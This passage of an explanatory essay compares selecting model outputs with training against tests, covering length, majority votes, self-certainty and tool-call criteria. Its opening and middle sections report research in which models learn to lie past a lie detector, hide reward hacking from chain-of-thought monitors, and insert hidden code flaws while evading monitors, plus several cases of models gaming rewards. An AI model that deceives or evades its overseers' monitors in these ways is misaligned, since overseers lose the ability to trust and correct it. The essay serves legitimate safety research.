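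A preliminary step in the experiment was closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Before either method was applied, Llama learned to imitate the preferred answers in a single pass through the data. With a detector that caught 70% of lies, about 30% of those answers were lies, according to the preference formula. Yet the model seldom lied after this step, whichever detector had been used. Cundy and Gleave found this surprising and suspect that one pass through such noisy data was too little for the model to learn the pattern. Longer imitation might therefore make the model lie more often.

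GRPO could also produce honest models. With the detector that caught about 70% of lies, a stronger KL penalty reduced the share of lies towards zero. But a more accurate reward model generally made honest models harder to produce, because it had learned more exactly which lies escaped detection. The detector then had to catch about 75% of lies, up from about 60%, before training produced a mostly honest model.

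These results come from one dataset, with simulated labellers and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Tests at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to work better on larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

### Which tests to train on

A reply to MacDermott accepts the calculation but denies that selection is always the better use of a test. It writes Bayes' rule in odds:

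$$\text{odds}(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\text{odds}(\text{aligned})$$

Training on a test usually lowers the first factor, because misaligned models learn to pass. But it may raise the second, because some models become aligned. In MacDermott's example the factors are 9 and 1/9, which gives even odds. If training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the odds would be 1.5, and training would be the better choice.

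Holding a test back also costs money. A developer who can afford only three training runs has a 55% chance that none of the three models passes. If the developer then releases one anyway, the overall chance of an aligned model is 23% rather than 50%. Training on the test would be worthwhile for this developer if it raised the base rate above 23%.

The timing of the training also matters. The reply suggests that a weak model early in training may not yet be able to fake a good result, so a penalty at that stage is more likely to change its actual behaviour. A more capable model with settled aims might only learn to pass the test. Some tests do harm at any stage. For instance, rewarding a model for admitting few mistakes favours one that conceals them over one that is mostly aligned and honest about its errors.

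*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, who argues that all training applies pressure to some stand-in for good behaviour, so developers can't avoid training on one. Bronson Schoen replies that developers need to keep a detector out of training. If they train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its reasoning and internal activations. If they train on the activations and can no longer detect bad behaviour, the model may only have become harder to read. Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and that breaking one needn't break the others.

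This seems right but incomplete, and it depends entirely on how the tests fail. The essay's own view is that developers should probably train on some tests and keep others for evaluation.

### Do held-back tests fail together?

Suppose 10% of a developer's models are aligned. The developer trains on test A until every misaligned model passes it, and keeps test B for the end. B originally passed 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If training on A hasn't affected B, a model that passes B still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if half of the misaligned models have changed in a way that also gets them past B, the chance falls to 15%. The developer wouldn't see this from B's results, because they would show only that more models passed than expected.

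The chain of thought is the best-known held-back test. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see it during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The reason comes from earlier OpenAI research by Baker and colleagues, in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning kept exploiting flaws in coding tasks but no longer made this obvious in its reasoning. OpenAI has discovered that graders read the chain of thought by accident in some of its training runs. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the effects.

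However, keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that the reasoning can become misleading even when the monitor used in training sees only the final output. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. The reasoning also influences the output that follows it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to precede safe-looking outputs, rewarding those outputs reinforces the reasoning as well. The paper offers a remedy for each problem.

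A held-back test can also weaken for reasons unrelated to any monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what their chain of thought contains. Better base models also did more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

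*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a more encouraging result from an Anthropic experiment that rewarded a model for inserting hidden flaws in code. The model's reasoning helped it succeed against a monitor that read only the code or only the reasoning. When the model trained against both monitors at once, it couldn't use its reasoning to do better without alerting the monitor reading it. So tests that miss different flaws may be hard to beat together, but a developer who trains on both can no longer use either as an independent check.

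How a developer trains against one test also affects whether the tests held back still work. Nanda expects that if a model trains against a fixed probe (a small classifier that reads internal activations), a new probe trained afterwards will probably still work. Retraining the probe every hundred steps worries him more, because the model might end up with activations that no such probe can read. In the lie-detector experiment, many lies from the model that lied 93% of the time still got much higher detector scores than truthful answers, even though they fell below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave still recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training.

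The equivalent precaution for one-shot selection is to judge a sample of the winning drafts with a second check that wasn't used to choose them. The frozen teacher hasn't adapted to either check, so the second is less able to catch bad winners only where it makes the same mistakes as the first. Marking a few hundred drafts by hand would show how often that happens.

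## Which crude structural criteria help to select, and what happens when they are trained on?

Suppose a frozen teacher ends 30% of its answers to maths questions with a check, such as putting the number back into the equation. Those answers are right 70% of the time and the others 50%, so the teacher is right 56% of the time. A short program can detect the checks without evaluating the maths. If the teacher generates eight drafts, at least one contains a check 94% of the time. A system that picks at random from the drafts with a check, or from all eight if none has one, is right 69% of the time. With more drafts, this figure approaches 70%.

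Suppose a developer rewards a model for ending its answers with a check. The easiest way to earn the reward is to add "substituting back confirms this" to every answer, whatever came before. The model then earns the full reward but is still right 56% of the time. The check also no longer helps to select an answer, because every draft has one. Partway through training, with empty checks on half of the answers that used to lack one, an answer with a check would be right only 59% of the time.

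Training may turn out better than this. If those answers are more accurate because of real checking, a model that learned to check properly every time would be right 70% of the time. But an empty check earns the same reward, so the result depends heavily on which habit training strengthens first. A student that imitates the selected answers learns from the whole text, and would be right 69% of the time if it imitated them perfectly. A weaker student may learn the closing phrase sooner than the reasoning, which would leave its accuracy between 56% and 69%.

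Even selection helps only if checked drafts are right more often than unchecked drafts for the same question. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The teacher gets 77% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones right, and it checks half of its answers to easy questions but only a tenth of its answers to hard ones. On each question, checked and unchecked answers are equally likely to be right. Across all questions, checked answers are still right 70% of the time and unchecked answers 50%, as before. Yet choosing a checked draft for each question leaves accuracy at 56%. A developer who filtered a training set this way would see its accuracy rise to 70%, but only because five sixths of the remaining answers would be to easy questions.

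### Gates, tie-breaks and weighted terms

A developer can combine a learned scorer with a structural criterion in several ways. One is a gate, which discards every draft that fails the criterion before the scorer selects from the rest. If 30% of drafts pass, eight drafts leave an average of 2.4 candidates.

This lowers the pressure on the scorer. In the earlier winner's-curse example with equally good drafts, the winner of eight would score 1.42 points too high on average. With the gate, the figure is 0.63 points whenever at least one draft passes. The earlier one-in-a-thousand trick wins 0.8% of the time without the gate. With the gate it wins 0.29% of the time, if the scorer chooses among all eight drafts when none passes. But if every trick ends with a check, the gate gives no protection and the figure stays at 0.8%. (The limit Kp holds either way, since extra criteria can't loosen it.)

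The gate also throws away good drafts. A perfect scorer would find a right answer among eight drafts 99.9% of the time without the gate and 91% with it. If the scorer is no better than chance, the gate raises accuracy from 56% to 69%. So a gate is most useful with a weak scorer. Drawing 27 drafts would leave the scorer about eight candidates after the gate, but a rare fault could then become 27 times as likely.

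A tie-break applies the criterion only to drafts with equal scores. A misleading criterion does little harm here, because it never overrides a difference in score. Learned scorers give decimals that hardly ever tie, so the developer has to round them or treat small differences as ties. But with a coarse scorer, a tie-break can matter a great deal. If a program marks answers only right or wrong, and five of eight are right, the criterion alone decides which of the five is selected.

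The developer can also add the criterion to the score:

$$\text{total}=\text{proxy score}+w\,c$$

Here c is 1 if the draft contains a check and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight. Suppose the best draft with a check scores 2.0 and the best without one scores 2.8. The draft with a check loses if w is 0.5 and wins if w is 1. Once w exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest scores, any draft with a check beats any draft without one. The term then acts as a gate, except that the scorer still chooses among all eight drafts when none has a check. For eight normally distributed scores, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 2.85 standard deviations and exceeds five about 1% of the time.

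A weight of 500 has much the same effect as a weight of 5 in selection, but in training it could outweigh the quality score. Even a small weight in training rewards an empty check.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a process reward model, a learned scorer that rates each step of a solution, during reinforcement learning on maths problems. One version used it as a weighted term, adding the average step rating to the reward for a correct final answer. The other, called PROF, used it as a filter to choose which solutions to train on. PROF ranked correct solutions by their average rating, minus a deduction for having only one step or too many, and kept the highest. That deduction is a structural criterion, applied as a weighted term in the ranking.

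| Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Step ratings added to the reward | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| Filter on correct solutions | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| Filter on correct and incorrect solutions | 51.7% | 22.7% |

When the reward included the ratings, the model learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that raised its average rating. The filter avoided this, but when it was also applied to incorrect solutions, the Llama model did slightly worse than with ordinary training.

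The filter was far from accurate. Another language model judged that 26% of the correct solutions from the untrained 7B model contained flawed reasoning. Discarding the lower-ranked half removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed 50%. PROF shows that the same signal can help as a filter and do harm as a reward, although it selects repeatedly from a model that is still changing, not once from a frozen teacher.

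### Length

Length is the easiest structural criterion to measure. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose among answers from unchanged models. Four open reasoning models each wrote 20 answers to every question in three maths competitions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers when reasoning length alone determined the choice.

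| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 28.9 | 47.7 | 63.4 |
| R1-32B | 37.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| R1-670B | 58.9 | 78.2 | 83.3 |

The team also tested the models on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, for a total of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The shortest chain did worse than a random one in four of them. Each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

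Their best method combines length with a vote. It stops all the drafts as soon as three have finished reasoning, takes the most common answer among the three, and breaks ties in favour of the shortest chain. This beat a vote among all the drafts in nearly every comparison and saved time. Taking only the shortest chain fell behind the vote for three of the four models as the number of drafts grew. For QwQ-32B, generating more drafts made the shortest chain slightly less accurate.

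Preferring short reasoning makes sense only when comparing answers to the same question. LN-Super-49B used about 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of the maths questions and 16,600 on the hardest third, so a single limit of 10,000 tokens would discard mainly answers to hard questions. On the hardest third of the science questions, correct answers were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models and no shorter for the fourth. These averages mix different questions, so they don't rule out an advantage for shorter reasoning among answers to the same question.

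Hassid and colleagues then trained students on the same criterion. QwQ-32B wrote ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the team fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-32B on the shortest, the longest or a random answer to each. The student trained on the shortest answers averaged 57.9% on the maths competitions, compared with 56.0% for the longest and 56.3% for random answers. That student's reasoning was about 6% shorter than that of the student trained on random answers, and it was not rewarded for shortening it further. Selecting once from a frozen teacher and then imitating the selected answers therefore helped a little here.

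Earlier work had found an advantage for long answers. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with machine-written responses. It compared this model with one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples carefully curated by people. GPT-4 preferred the long-response model's answers 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model's 28.3%, with the rest tied. Training on the longest responses also worked better than training on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 had rated highest.

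Judges can favour long answers for their length alone, but the two models' answers were about equally long. People told to ignore length also preferred the new model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. However, Zhao and colleagues selected across prompts, not among several answers to the same prompt. Prompts that call for long answers probably made up a larger share of the selected set, which may explain some of the gain.

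Long responses were better examples for a chatbot in 2024, but short chains were more often right in the 2025 reasoning models. The check in the worked example could also start to favour worse responses. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction in a chain of thought. R1-32B's correct maths chains contained an average of 95 such words, and its wrong chains contained 352. Wrong chains were longer, but they usually contained more of these words even when compared with correct chains of similar length. A program that scored chains higher for these words, as a sign of careful checking, would have favoured the worse chains.

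The closest comparison of selecting and training on length favours training. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used versions of Llama-7B for three kinds of task: general questions, technical questions and dialogue. They either drew eight answers and kept the longest, or trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward for length alone. The reward was

$$1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|$$

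where L is a target length. A rambling answer therefore lost reward once it went past the target. The table shows how often simulated judges preferred the result to an answer from the original model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of 8 drafts | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Training on length, with a KL penalty | 56% | 59% | 64% |
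| Training on length, without the penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Training on a learned scorer, with a KL penalty | 58% | 58% | 63% |

Training on length with the KL penalty did about as well as training on a scorer learned from comparisons. Any preference the judges had for length itself can't fully explain this, because on general questions and dialogue the model trained this way beat the longest-of-8 method while writing shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers instead. Removing the penalty lowered performance on dialogue by 13 points.

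These are old, small models, and longest-of-8 selection doesn't show what a length gate combined with a good scorer could do. Still, the result is an exception to the idea that models always learn to satisfy crude criteria without adding substance. Adding useful detail is one way to make an answer longer, and it may have been the easiest way under a KL penalty and a target length.

Developers also penalise length to offset a scorer's bias towards it. Rafailov and colleagues added such a penalty to direct preference optimisation. At small distances from the starting model, the corrected model had a lower win rate than the uncorrected one. Over-optimisation remained and may have got worse, so the bias towards length wasn't the only flaw that training exploited. Length explained more of the change in outputs for smaller models than for larger ones.

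### Agreement between answers

Majority vote, which returns the most common of several sampled answers, and model confidence are useful comparisons for structural criteria. A program can measure agreement and confidence without knowing whether any answer is right, and a model can raise both without becoming more accurate. Neither is purely structural, though, because agreement depends on what the answers say and confidence depends on the words the model chose.

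According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), if each answer is independently right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. In the worked example, with every question equally hard, a vote among nine answers would raise accuracy from 56% to 64%, even if all the wrong answers agreed with each other. With the easy and hard questions from before, the result is much less impressive:

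| Questions | One answer is right | The majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 97% |
| Hard | 35% | 17% |
| All | 56% | 57% |

The vote reinforces the teacher's most frequent answer, whether right or wrong. But if the wrong answers to a hard question are all different, the right one can win with well under half the votes. This is often possible for maths problems with numerical answers, but not for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

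Training on agreement repeats this strengthening many times. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B generate 32 answers to each problem and rewarded those that matched the majority, so the reward didn't require knowing the correct answer. At first the method did about as well as reinforcement learning with known correct answers, and it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on new competition problems.

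On DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as agreement and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because an answer that is always the same wins every vote. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at the peak, which requires a small set of problems with known answers.

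A model can also keep reasoning correctly but give the wrong final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a small Qwen model that trained on majority votes for science problems. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. In the other, it derived the right formula for a question about a rotating wheel, then again answered 0. All the drafts agreed on 0, so both answers earned the full reward.

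Taking a majority vote over more answers generally makes selection more reliable, but it can make training fail sooner. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), drawing 16 or more answers per question led to earlier collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training on a majority reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

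This can also ruin the model as a teacher for later selection. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, point out that the correct answer can disappear from the drafts early in training, and then no scorer can choose it. Developers can add a bonus for rare answers to keep more of them in play. In Hwang and Hwang's analysis of models with one leading answer, the bonus prevents collapse only if its weight exceeds

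$$\frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

where G is the number of answers per question. For 32 answers this is 0.29. The required weight is two to three times larger if the bonus enters after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation, so the same weighted term can fail just because of where the developer adds it. On a set of 500 maths problems, a bonus added before the division kept more correct answers among the drafts and raised the chance that at least one of 32 was right. It also made single answers less accurate than training on agreement without the bonus. Methods that encourage all answers equally can't correct a wrong majority, because they leave the order of the answers unchanged.

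Researchers don't agree on when training on agreement works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority votes can replace verified answers as a reward, and calls the wider question unsettled. It notes that some reported gains may come from spurious rewards or from test questions the model had already seen. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training on majority votes failed sharply with three Qwen models, while a method that also used rephrased versions of the questions stayed stable. Requiring an answer to stay the same when the question is reworded makes the criterion harder to satisfy trivially, but a model that answered 0 to everything would presumably still pass.

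### The model's own confidence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance, averaged over the answer. *Two is better than one* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and π_t is the model's distribution for token t. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, self-certainty is zero if each has a probability of one half, 0.51 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 1.61 if they are 99% and 1%.

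To select with this score, a system keeps the draft that the teacher was most confident about. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities but no separate scorer. The system may keep a confident mistake, but selecting it doesn't make the teacher more confident next time.

Training a model on self-certainty can raise the score while making its answers worse. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that self-certainty kept rising in two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, while their accuracy on maths problems fell to zero. In *Two is better than one*, answers shrank to templates of about 100 tokens when self-certainty was the only reward. A model can be highly certain of every word in a fixed template because the template is very predictable. To prevent this, the paper combines self-certainty with agreement between final answers and adds an extra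 limit on how far the model can change.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tracked this process in models that reason about code. Rewards for certainty helped early in training, but from step 10 to step 100, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. A comparison model trained with GRPO still wrote about 5,300 tokens. Under the certainty rewards, repetition rose at least seventeenfold, and the models stopped producing the long chains of reasoning that hard problems need.

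Hassid and colleagues also got better results from frozen models by choosing the shorter answers. But those answers were complete attempts, written without any incentive to be brief. The code models became brief because brevity made them more certain, so the length of their answers meant something quite different.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that training on self-certainty stayed stable for every number of drafts tested but hardly improved accuracy, while training on several related measures of confidence collapsed. The studies used different models and settings, so it is hard to say which outcome a developer should expect.

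### Tool calls

The number of tool calls is a natural criterion for models that search the web, because some questions need information from several pages. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, used it to choose training examples for Qwen2.5-7B. In each round, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 8,000 questions during reinforcement learning, and the selection combined a gate, a tie-break and a ranking:

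1. An attempt had to earn a reward of at least 0.7. The reward was 0 for the wrong format, 0.5 for the right format with a wrong answer and 1 for the right format with a right answer. Only correct, well-formatted attempts could therefore pass.
2. If several attempts at one question passed, the team kept the one with the most tool calls.
3. From the attempts kept in this round and earlier ones, the team chose the 2,000 with the most tool calls.

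The original model then learned to imitate these examples, and the next round of reinforcement learning started from the resulting model. The number of tool calls affected only the selection, not the reward.

Because the selection is repeated, a tendency to run extra searches can build up. The average number of searches rose with each round, although most questions needed only three.

| Average accuracy after each round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
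|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveSearch, question sets used in training | 74.2% | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, same sets | 74.5% | 74.9% | 73.8% |
| EvolveSearch, other question sets | 51.5% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, other sets | 51.6% | 52.7% | 53.2% |

By the third round, EvolveSearch was 2.4 points ahead on the question sets used in training but only half a point ahead on the others. This gain can't be attributed to the tool-call criterion alone, because the same procedure also selected for correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the filter on tool calls and trained on 4,000 to 16,000 examples, accuracy on the question sets used in training was between 75.2% and 75.6%, at most a point below the third round and no worse than the second. In a separate comparison with 2,000 examples each time, every filtering rule helped.

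Ranking attempts across questions by number of tool calls also changes which questions remain. Attempts at questions that one search can answer will rarely make the top 2,000, so the student is trained on few examples of stopping early. That may suit a model meant for difficult research, but it could make a general assistant slower without making it more accurate.

Rewarding the model directly for each search would be riskier. It could send the same query ten times, the maximum EvolveSearch allowed, and get the full reward without retrieving anything new. The selection keeps a response with ten identical searches only if its answer is also correct.
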